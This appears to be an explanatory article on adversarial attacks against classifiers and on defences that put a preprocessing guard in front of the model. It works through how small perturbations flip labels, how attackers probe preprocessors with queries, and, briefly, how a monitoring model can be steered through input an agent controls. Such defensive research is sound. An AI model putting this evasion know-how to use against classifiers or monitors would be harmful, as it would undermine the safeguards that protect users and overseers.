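# Separating a security preprocessing module from the classifier in a machine learning system

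## Classifiers, attacks on their inputs, and a guard in front

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a sound recording, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training procedure fits its rules to labelled examples. Classifiers filter spam, verify faces and screen for malicious software, so some people have a reason to want a wrong label, and a small, deliberate change to the input is often enough to get one. One family of defences puts a guard stage (or guard) in front of the classifier, which cleans or rewrites every input and passes the result on. The guard and classifier together make up a guarded system, which is what an outside user or attacker interacts with.

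### What a classifier computes

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as a function from a list of d numbers to a category in a finite set. Its running example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d is 784, and the categories are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network usually computes a probability for every category, then outputs the most probable one as the label. Colour photographs need much longer lists. ResNet-50, a common image network, takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

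The length of the list matters a good deal, and this is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and takes the label from the sign of the total. Suppose one tells cats from dogs in grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain picture scores +1, where a positive score means "cat". An attacker then lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Hardly anyone would notice this change, which is two or three brightness steps out of 255. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 pixels together lower it by 2, to −1, and the label becomes "dog". In an image of only 100 pixels, the same change would lower the score by 0.02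 and leave the label as "cat".

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less than an attack does, because its changes are not lined up with the weights. If each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.02.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% on untouched images to 99% on altered ones. A quarter of the brightness range is not a tiny change, but they argue that people can still read the digits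 easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a deep image network.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the vulnerability of deep networks to their being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that an input and its altered copy fall on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation for deep networks, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic for linear models, and the attack works on both.

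### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to an original input x but that the classifier gives a label other than the true label of x. The change must also be deliberate, so if the classifier mistakes an unaltered, blurry photograph of a dog for a cat, that is an ordinary error. A dog photograph repainted until people see a cat doesn't qualify either, because it is too far from the original. The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004, where a few well-chosen changes to an email fooled a linear classifier and left the message readable.

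The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. The maximum-change norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single input number. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same formula used for the straight-line distance between two points. In the cat example, the alteration has a maximum change of 0.01 and a Euclidean length of 1, which is twice as large as needed to reach the boundary. For a linear classifier, the shortest Euclidean distance to the boundary is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. In this example, that distance is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, or a change of 0.005 per pixel.

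Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. Changing one of the 10,000 pixels from black to white has size 1 under both norms. Shifting every pixel by 8/255, about 0.031, gives a maximum change of only 0.031 but a Euclidean length of about 3.1. A Euclidean budget of 1 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while a maximum-change budget of 8/255, the usual figure for the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection, allows the second but not the first. Euclidean budgets can also be on different scales. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), on cleaning images with a generative model, uses a budget of 1, whereas Athalye and colleagues scale the distance by the number of pixels and use 0.005, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

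Neither norm measures what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left uses up an enormous budget, yet the change is imperceptible. For malicious software, the natural limit is instead that the altered program must still run and do its work.

### Measuring accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a system labels correctly. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page lists a clean accuracy of 80.858% for ResNet-50 with its current default weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy loss is the number of percentage points by which clean accuracy falls when the guard is switched on. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the system still labels correctly under a stated attack.

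In an example with 1,000 test images, the classifier labels 950 correctly alone and 930 with the guard in front, so the guard lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. An attacker then alters each image within the budget and turns 330 of those 930 correct labels into wrong ones, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. This is easy to confuse with the attack's success rate, which is 330 out of 930, or about 35%, when counted only over images labeled correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy also requires labels to be correct, not just stable. A classifier that labels every image a cat gives the same answer under any attack, but on ten equally common categories its robust accuracy would be 10%.

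Bhagoji and colleagues report that their defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by about 0.5 to 2% in most cases. They trained a new classifier on the transformed data, so this figure is for a defence that changes both the preprocessing and the classifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that an unprotected image classifier had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks.

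Robust accuracy means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. It is also an optimistic figure, since the attack may have missed alterations that would have worked. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks. Testing at a single budget also measures accuracy at only one attack strength. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attack may fall behind as the attack gets stronger.

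### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the guard in full, including their learned parameters. If the guard makes random choices, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the probability distribution but not the values drawn from it. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers test against white-box attackers anyway because a system that withstands them does not depend on secrecy.

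"Grey-box" is a looser term. NIST uses it for everything between full knowledge and almost none, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. From here on, it means an attacker who knows the classifier but not the guard, which is the most interesting case for guarded systems. Such an attacker is quite plausible, because anyone can download the weights of ResNet-50, while a company that uses them may not disclose what it has put in front. Bhagoji and colleagues study a similar attacker, who knows the training data and the classifier's design and trains a copy, but doesn't know that a defence exists.

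The attacker with the least access can only send queries and read the labels that come back. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that labels alone can suffice; its method starts with a large alteration and shrinks it while the label stays wrong. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A service that also returns confidence scores gives the attacker more information. Biggio and Roli point out that even a query-only attacker always knows something about the system. For example, someone who queries an animal recogniser knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. Such an attacker can build a substitute model, attack that, and send the result to the real system, where it often works too.

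### One image from upload to label

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to a service built on ResNet-50.

1. A decoder turns the compressed file into a grid of pixel values.
2. The service shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 232 pixels long, cuts out the central 224 by 224, and rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1. These are the settings that PyTorch supplies with the model. The result is x.
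3. The guard computes g(x), normally an image of the same size.
4. The classifier f, which here includes a last fixed shift and scaling of the colour values, computes 1,000 probabilities.
5. The service returns the most probable label, perhaps with its probability.

Steps 3 and 4 can be written as f(g(x)), where the guard g runs first and the classifier f second. This notation follows Athalye and colleagues, who describe a previously trained classifier f and a preprocessor g for which g(x) ≈ x. A good guard meets two requirements. For a clean input x, f(g(x)) should equal f(x). For an adversarial input x′, f(g(x′)) should be the true label, even though f(x′) is not. A guard that does nothing meets the first requirement but not the second. A guard that replaces every picture with the same grey rectangle defeats every attack, but the classifier then gives every picture the same label.

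The attacker in this example controls the uploaded file directly and x only indirectly. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes access to the preprocessing module's input, for instance through a compromised camera, as the more realistic assumption. Any alteration must then survive decoding, shrinking and cropping before it reaches the guard.

### Ordinary preprocessing is not a guard

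The system would need step 2 even if there were no attackers. Most learning algorithms expect inputs of a fixed size, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains, so an image of any other size must be scaled first. Without the guard, the classifier still works, and it usually works slightly better on clean images. A rough test for telling a guard from a step like scaling is therefore whether the classifier still works without it.

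Weakening attacks does not distinguish a security module from ordinary preprocessing, which weakens them too. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that classifiers looked less vulnerable once the experimenters restored the usual resizing and cropping, which many earlier evaluations had left out. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) measured the effect on attackers who see only labels. A single preprocessor in front of the classifier made leading attacks up to seven times less effective. This protection was unintended, and attackers could overcome it by using a few hundred queries to work out what the preprocessor did. Attacks that took the preprocessor into account were as effective as attacks on the classifier alone. Sitawarin and colleagues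 conclude that evaluations should cover the whole pipeline.

The same operation can be ordinary preprocessing or a security measure, depending on its purpose. JPEG compression can be used to save storage or to remove small alterations. Good resizing software applies anti-aliasing, a form of smoothing, to maintain image quality when it shrinks a picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends anti-aliasing as protection against pictures designed to turn into something else when shrunk. The paper also compares input filtering with input sanitisation in conventional software, where programmers have long screened what users type before passing it to a database.

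### The alternative: training the classifier to resist

The main rival to a guard is adversarial training, which changes f itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss available within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

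Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the true label and δ for the attacker's change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it by repeatedly attacking the model as it learns. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The classifier's average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%.

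Generating attacks during training takes a lot of computation, and the trained model usually loses clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models on several test collections. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 8/255, their clean accuracy ranged from 82 to 94% and their robust accuracy from 27 to 64%. On ImageNet, with a maximum change of 4/255, the ranges were 50 to 84% and 26 to 64%. Robust models still had substantially lower clean accuracy than undefended models of the same architecture. The only exception was CIFAR-10 with changes limited by Euclidean distance, where some robust models matched or beat the undefended reference. Training against attacks limited by one norm also gives only limited protection against attacks limited by another, as Athalye and colleagues note.

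A separate guard appeals to people who cannot retrain the classifier or would rather not. Retraining may be costly, and *NADD* (2026) describes robustness to new attacks without retraining as a largely unsolved problem for adversarial training. The classifier may also belong to another company, which will not retrain it on request. A guard in front can work with many models, an advantage that *Fragile by Design* (2025) stresses for defences that clean the input.

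## What it means for the guard to be separate

Writing a guarded system as f(g(x)) specifies only that the guard g runs before the classifier f. The two may run in the same process or in different data centres. One team may train both, or the guard's builders may never have seen the classifier. "Separate" can therefore mean four things, and a system can be separate in some of these senses but not others.

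### Four kinds of separation

Separation at run time means the guard runs as its own process or service and passes processed data to the classifier. Engineers can restart or move the guard without restarting or changing the classifier.

The guard and the classifier are separate in training if each learned its weights without the other. Engineers can break this separation by fitting a guard to a particular classifier, or a classifier to a particular guard. A fixed operation such as JPEG compression has no weights to fit to a classifier, but engineers can still fit a classifier to it.

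Separation in ownership and release means that different teams or companies maintain the two components and issue new versions on their own schedules.

The guard and the classifier are separate in knowledge when an attacker knows one but not the other, as the grey-box attacker does. This separation can end without any change to the system, for example if someone publishes the guard's code.

Gmail sends attachments to specialised scanners, such as one for PDF files and one for Windows programs, and a neural network called Magika helps to pick the scanner by identifying the file type. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file misled Magika in 90% of cases. The paper's defence adds a separate step before the network, which scrambles the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads with a secret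 key. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm that normally runs for ten rounds or more. The network is trained to identify file types from the scrambled bytes. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has put the defence into production.

This guard is separate in only one of the four senses, which is that the attacker does not have the key. It runs in the same pipeline as the network, the network was trained on the guard's output, and Google owns both.

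The Gmail guard also fails the rough test for telling a guard from ordinary preprocessing, which is whether the classifier still works without it. A network trained on scrambled bytes would probably do poorly on plain ones, even though the scrambling is there only for security. The test works only for a classifier trained on unguarded inputs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer adds a layer to a model's code that resizes each image by a random factor before the first learned layer. The resizing layer shares a process, a file and an owner with the classifier. Anyone who reads the code knows how it works, except for the random factor drawn for each image. If the developer added it after training, the classifier's weights do not depend on it and the classifier still works without it, so this guard is separate from the classifier only in training.

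A guard can run on a different server, or at a different company, and still depend on the classifier it was trained with. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, trained a neural network as a guard to clean images before an existing classifier labels them. Training penalised the network for any difference between its output and the original image, and for the classifier's error on that output. The classifier's weights stayed fixed, so it works as before if someone removes the guard. But the guard's weights depend on that classifier, and the training doesn't ensure that the guard would suit another one.

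Fine-tuning a classifier on the guard's outputs makes the classifier depend on the guard, which can make the guard hard to replace. Gmail's filter is an extreme case because using a new key requires training a new network.

When a provider silently resizes every upload, the resizing is separate from the classifier in two senses, because outsiders don't know about it and it may well run on a separate server. It still isn't a guard, because the provider added it to give the classifier images of the right size. An attacker who sees only labels has no reason to care about this distinction, since the resizing interferes with the attack whatever its purpose.

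### Guards that rewrite and detectors that reject

A detector also runs before the classifier, but it returns a verdict on the input. The system then refuses the input or passes it on unchanged. A transforming guard always passes on a version of the input, so the user always gets a label.

When a separate guard can reject inputs, the definition of robustness has to account for rejections. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) calls a system with a detector robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within the perturbation budget. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

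Rejecting an altered image sounds easier than labelling it correctly, but Tramèr proves that the two are closely related. A detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return the label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of this one until the detector accepts one, and return that label.

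The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the original clean image, which lies within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The search would take far too long for a deep network, so this method does not give a practical classifier.

It is still a useful check on published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a maximum change of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) has a related result. In a formal game between a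 defender and an attacker, detecting bad inputs and mitigating their effect are equivalent for classification but not for tasks where a model generates its output.

Most filters that developers put around language models are closer to detectors than to transforming guards. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes two well-known ones. Llama Guard is a model that classifies the messages going into and out of a conversation, and NeMo Guardrails runs programmable rules over the flow of a dialogue. Llama Guard outputs a verdict on a message, whereas a transforming guard outputs a new version of the message.

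Some two-stage classifiers are not guarded systems, although they resemble them. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes a road-sign recogniser whose first stage predicts the sign's shape from laser-scanner data and whose second stage chooses among the signs of that shape. The first stage narrows the list of possible labels but does not change the image.

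### Where the guard runs

In the simplest layout, the guard is a library call. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a tutorial for a library that tests image models, adds a guard by passing one extra parameter to the code that wraps the classifier. Its example uses JPEG compression on 12 overhead images. With the guard on, the classifier correctly labelled 7 clean images instead of 9, and 7 attacked images instead of 4. Twelve images are too few to draw conclusions from, and the tutorial computed the attack against the classifier without its guard. The tutorial also trains a detector, which flagged all 12 attacked images but had been trained on those same images. It flagged only 3 of 12 images from a different attack.

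A guard can also run as a separate service that several classifiers share. This adds a network call for each input, but the guard's owners can update it in one place.

A company that buys its classifier from someone else can put a gateway in front of the seller's interface. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes such add-on defences for models whose insides the defender cannot see, and warns that changing a clean input may change the label the classifier gives it. A defence that only adjusts the returned scores can leave the label alone.

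The gateway's builders can learn about the classifier only by sending it inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that when the classifier may be corrupt, correcting its answers through queries alone is, for some tasks, no easier than learning the task from scratch. The proof uses labels with no pattern, so knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict any other. Photographs are far more regular, so the result doesn't show that a gateway for an ordinary image classifier must fail.

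An attacker may own the phone or camera that runs both components, so keeping either one secret is difficult. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, cite a study of Android apps that use TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. More than 87% of the apps were structurally similar to one another, and an attack succeeded on all ten apps chosen to represent them.

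Devices also tend to run compact networks, and guards may work less well with these. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tested six preprocessing defences at four attack strengths on two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. None gave useful protection on either, although a more conventional network partly recovered. A guard's results on a large server model are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a phone.

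Some systems split the work between a device and the cloud. *GateDrain* (2026) studies one in which a small model on the device labels the inputs it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. A guard in front of the small model can change that model's confidence as well as its labels, so it can affect how much traffic reaches the cloud and what that costs.

### What is known about real deployments

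Little public evidence exists on guards in real services. Nasr and colleagues describe Gmail's in unusual detail, reporting that it takes less than a microsecond per file and that accuracy dropped when they used more rounds of AES. Companies have little reason to publish such details, since some of the protection may depend on attackers not having them. There seems to be no public count of how many services run a transforming guard or which transformations they use.

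The research literature doesn't fill this gap. Chen and Babar's survey covers 52 papers on security threats to software built on machine learning, of which 30 concern models, 15 data and only 7 whole systems. Toolkits show what developers could install, which is weaker evidence than a record of use. Combining tools is also awkward. *Landseer* (2026), which presents a framework for testing defences together, reports that defences are often released with different assumptions about input and output formats.

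### The reference monitor

Operating-system designers faced a similar problem much earlier, when they wanted one component to check every request. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which compares each attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three demands:

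- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two demands themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was also too large for anyone to verify as a checking mechanism itself, since it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Several teams had broken into it.

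Whether a guard is always invoked depends on the system's layout, and a learned guard can be placed as well as any other. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor for a language model's tool calls that runs as the only proxy between the model's client and the tools, so every call must pass through it. An input guard could sit in the same position. A guard turned on by a library parameter is much weaker, because a developer can forget to set the parameter. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), on the security of AI agents, makes the point that moving a check outside the model is not enough unless the check covers every path. A nightly batch job that calls the classifier directly would be an uncovered path.

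A learned guard that runs in its own process with read-only weights is tamper-proof in the narrow sense that users cannot change it. But they still choose its input, and a well-chosen input can make it produce a harmful output without changing its weights. *Ring-0 by Default* raises the same problem for a model that serves as a monitor, which still receives text that the agent controls. This may not count as tampering in Anderson's sense, since he was concerned with changes to the mechanism itself, but the attacker gets much the same result.

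Verification is the one demand that a learned guard cannot currently meet. This is partly because even a modest neural network has many thousands of weights, none of which has a meaning that an inspector could check. The larger difficulty is that nobody can write down what the right output is. Anderson's mechanism checks each request against a list, so every request has a correct answer. A guard is supposed to return an image that the classifier will label correctly, and no list of such images exists. Simple guards have the same problem. An inspector can verify that a JPEG routine compresses images properly and still not know whether compression removes an attack.

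Testing is a poor substitute. Anderson observes that a system's security remains unknown after a team of hired attackers fails to break into it. High robust accuracy leaves the same uncertainty.

A system can be designed so that its security does not depend on the learned component. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a design in which a small fixed check runs last and can refuse whatever the learned component proposes. Even an attacker who completely controls the learned component cannot get a forbidden request approved. The check still depends on its hand-written rules being correct, and verifying its code would not reveal a mistake in them.

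A guarded classifier has the opposite order. The guard runs first, then a learned classifier, and the system outputs the classifier's label directly. A fixed rule after the classifier could limit what happens next, for instance by requiring a person to approve a large payment after a face match, but no simple rule can check whether the match was correct.

### The argument that a guard can only remove errors

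If nobody can verify a guard, it would help to know that adding one never makes things worse. Nguyen and colleagues offer an argument to this effect. Call the classifier C, the guard D and the guarded system C′, so that C′(x) = C(D(x)). Let M be the set of all legitimate images that C mislabels, and M′ the set that C′ mislabels. The claim is that M′ lies inside M and is strictly smaller. It has four premises:

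1. Adding the guard leaves C unchanged, so M stays the same.
2. The attack produces some adversarial examples, and all of them lie in M.
3. The guard repairs at least one of these examples, meaning that C labels the cleaned version correctly.
4. For every image outside M, C still gives the correct label after the guard has processed it.

By premise 4, C′ is right wherever C was right, so everything in M′ is also in M. By premises 2 and 3, at least one image in M is not in M′, so M′ is strictly smaller. Nguyen and colleagues measure robustness by how rarely an input is in the error set or within a small distance of it, and shrinking the set cannot reduce robustness by this measure.

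The argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, that the guard creates no new errors, which is most of what the argument is meant to prove. Suppose there are ten images and C mislabels images 1, 2 and 3. A guard that corrects the error on image 1 but causes one on image 7 still leaves three errors, on images 2, 3 and 7. An attacker can now use image 7, which was safe before. The premise also has to hold for every legitimate image, including all the slightly altered ones that attackers search through.

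Their own experiments on handwritten digits contradict it. They trained one guard against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, and another against the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which is slower but finds smaller alterations. The table shows the share of digits labelled correctly. "Old attack" examples were computed against the classifier alone, and "new attack" examples were computed against the guarded system.

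| System | No attack | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, FGSM | 99.45% | 0.72% | – |
| With guard trained on FGSM | 96.77% | 88.5% | 13.75% |
| Classifier alone, CW | 99.45% | 0.03% | – |
| With guard trained on CW | 98.6% | 95.42% | 0.14% |

The column without an attack is enough to refute premise 4. With the FGSM guard, accuracy fell by 2.68 points, so at least 268 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits were labelled correctly by C but not by C′. The figures for new attacks don't contradict the argument by themselves, because a "strictly smaller" error set may be smaller by just one image. But they show that the conclusion would be worth little even if every premise held.

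Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are ideal and present the proof as an intuition. They found that a guard trained once does not withstand new attacks, so they repeated the process. In each round, they attacked the latest system and trained a new guard on all the attacks so far. After five rounds, the system correctly labelled 56.57% of digits newly attacked with FGSM and 97.77% of clean digits. Repetition helped very little against CW, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs the process became too computationally demanding within two rounds.

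## How a guard transforms an input

Nguyen and colleagues' guards repaired attacked digits but also spoiled some clean ones, and anyone who chooses a guard has to weigh repairs against such damage. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *FENCEBOX*, write the choice as an optimisation problem. For a clean input x and its attacked version x′, the best guard solves

maximise over g: P[ f(g(x′)) = f(g(x)) ]

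This is the probability that the classifier gives both versions the same label after they pass through the guard. The formula alone has a useless solution, because a guard that turns every picture into the same grey rectangle reaches a probability of 1. Qiu and colleagues therefore add conditions, among them that the guard must not lower the classifier's accuracy and must add very little computation.

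Another formula puts repairs and damage into one sum:

minimise over g: error on clean inputs + λ × error on attacked inputs

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use this form to set up a guard for sound recordings. The number λ sets how much an error on an attacked input counts relative to an error on a clean one. Suppose a guard cuts the error on attacked inputs from 60% to 10% but raises the error on clean inputs from 1% to 5%. With λ = 1, the sum falls from 61 to 15. With λ = 0.05, which might suit a service that is rarely attacked, the sum rises from 4 to 5.5, so the service is better off without the guard. In both formulas, x′ comes from particular attacks, so the best guard against one attack may not be the best against another.

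### One standard form for equivalent inputs

Canonicalisation replaces an input with one agreed form when several forms mean the same thing. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, can encode é as a single character or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, but a spam filter that reads individual characters receives different sequences. Unicode normalisation turns both into the same sequence. A stronger version, NFKC, also replaces typographic variants, so ｆｒｅｅ, written in wide letters, becomes "free".

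A guard g that normalises text removes the differences between variants of the same character and keeps the rest. If a clean message x and its attacked copy x′ have the same standard form, then g(x′) = g(x), and any classifier gives them the same label. If their standard forms differ, the guard may have no effect on the attack. For example, the Cyrillic letter а looks like the Latin a, but Unicode treats them as different letters, so normalisation does not merge them. A developer could add a rule that merges look-alikes, but it would garble genuine Russian text. Deciding which characters are equivalent is also partly a matter of judgement, since the Unicode normalisation form NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, which changes the value.

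An image guard can decode an upload into pixels, apply any rotation that the file's metadata specifies, and write a new file in one fixed format without the metadata. This removes data hidden after the end of the image and prevents one program from showing a phone picture upright while another passes it to the classifier sideways. But a lossless format such as PNG preserves every pixel value, including any adversarial changes, so the guard has to alter the pixel values to remove those changes.

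### Rounding, smoothing and compression

Images usually hold more detail than a classifier needs. A grey pixel normally has 8 bits, or 256 levels from black to white, but people can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) hypothesizes that using fewer bits per pixel limits an attacker's options without harming the classifier's accuracy.

Whether rounding removes a small change depends on the starting value. For example, if the guard rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.25, an attacker who adds 0.1 changes the rounded result for some starting values but not for others.

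| Original value | Value after attack | Rounded original | Rounded attacked value | Change after the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The guard removes the change made to 0.50. The same change made to 0.60 crosses the boundary at 0.625, so the guard makes it two and a half times as large. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns more generally that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

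If pixel values lie evenly between the multiples, the two effects balance exactly. A change of 0.1 crosses a boundary in 40% of pixels and moves each of those by 0.25, for an average change of 0.1. In the linear cat classifier example, the attack changes each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01. About 400 pixels cross a boundary, and each lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. The total drop is 2, the same as without the guard, so the label is still "dog".

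Rounding works better when values cluster away from the boundaries, as MNIST pixels do near 0 and 1. A guard that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with the boundary at 0.5, removes most changes of 0.25, the size Goodfellow and colleagues used against their linear model. Photographs have no such gap between clusters because their pixels occur at every brightness.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbours, which destroys fine texture but keeps broad shapes. If eight pixels in a 3 by 3 square are 0.2 and an attacker sets the centre to 1, the mean of the nine is about 0.29, so a mean filter leaves a faint smudge. The median is 0.2, so a median filter removes the spot. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that median filtering worked better than mean or Gaussian smoothing in the feature-squeezing experiments. A median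 filter doesn't help if the attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.03, because the median rises by 0.03 too.

Rounding has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't remove a change that turns a black pixel white. In the experiments, rounding to fewer bits worked well against attacks with a small maximum or Euclidean change, and smoothing worked against attacks that altered a few pixels heavily. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has reason to combine the two methods.

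JPEG compression rounds the weights of patterns rather than pixel values. The encoder splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted mix of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It divides each weight by a number from a table and rounds the result, which the decoder later multiplies by the same number. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the divisor is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest one, so a weight of 45 comes back as 48 for the flat pattern and as 0 for the finest. An attack made of pixel-level speckle lies mostly in the fine patterns, so rounding removes it along with the picture's own fine detail. An attack that uses broad patterns mostly survives, and a weight near a rounding boundary can jump to the next level, as the value 0.60 did.

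### Random changes

A random guard transforms the same input differently each time, so an attacker cannot prepare for the exact version that reaches the classifier. *FENCEBOX* offers 15 transformations, several of them random. One shifts the picture by up to 16% of its side length, rotates it by up to 4 degrees, and rescales it by a factor between 0.84 and 1.16. Another crops the picture to a random part at least 66% as tall as the original and stretches that part to full size.

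Shifting the picture can disrupt an attack because the attack depends on position. In the cat example, each small change has the opposite sign to its own pixel's weight. If the guard moves the picture by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead. When neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel, and the attack moves the score by about 0.02 instead of 2.

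This small shift has little effect on the clean score because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. If they differ by about 0.05, the shift typically changes the score by only 0.1. The *FENCEBOX* setting allows shifts of up to 35 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide, which would ruin the linear classifier's answer on clean pictures too. A guard that shifts pictures this far only works with a classifier that can recognise a cat anywhere in the frame.

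Added noise mostly leaves the attack in place. If the guard adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to every pixel of the attacked cat image, the score stays at −1, give or take 0.2. To change the score by as much as the attack did, the noise would need a typical size of 1, which is the whole range from black to white. A deep network may react to noise differently from a linear classifier, but the calculation shows why several defences run a denoiser after adding noise. Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier defence that adds random noise and then runs denoising filters.

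A random guard also makes the label partly random. To address this, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, send many copies of an image through the guard and average the classifier's outputs. In their experiments, many images still received varying labels with about 10 copies but consistently received the right one with about 150. An evaluation that runs a random guard only once can therefore count a chance misclassification as a successful attack.

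### Learned reconstruction

Rounding and shifting work the same way on every kind of image. In 2017 and 2018, several groups built guards from networks trained on clean images, so that the guards' output would resemble those images.

MagNet (2017) used autoencoders. An autoencoder converts an image into an internal code and then back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the input and output images. A code of only 50 numbers, for example, cannot record 784 arbitrary pixel values, so training favours features that many digits share, such as strokes, and the code retains little speckle. MagNet rejected inputs that its detectors flagged as abnormal, for instance because reconstruction changed them a great deal, and passed reconstructions of the rest to the classifier.

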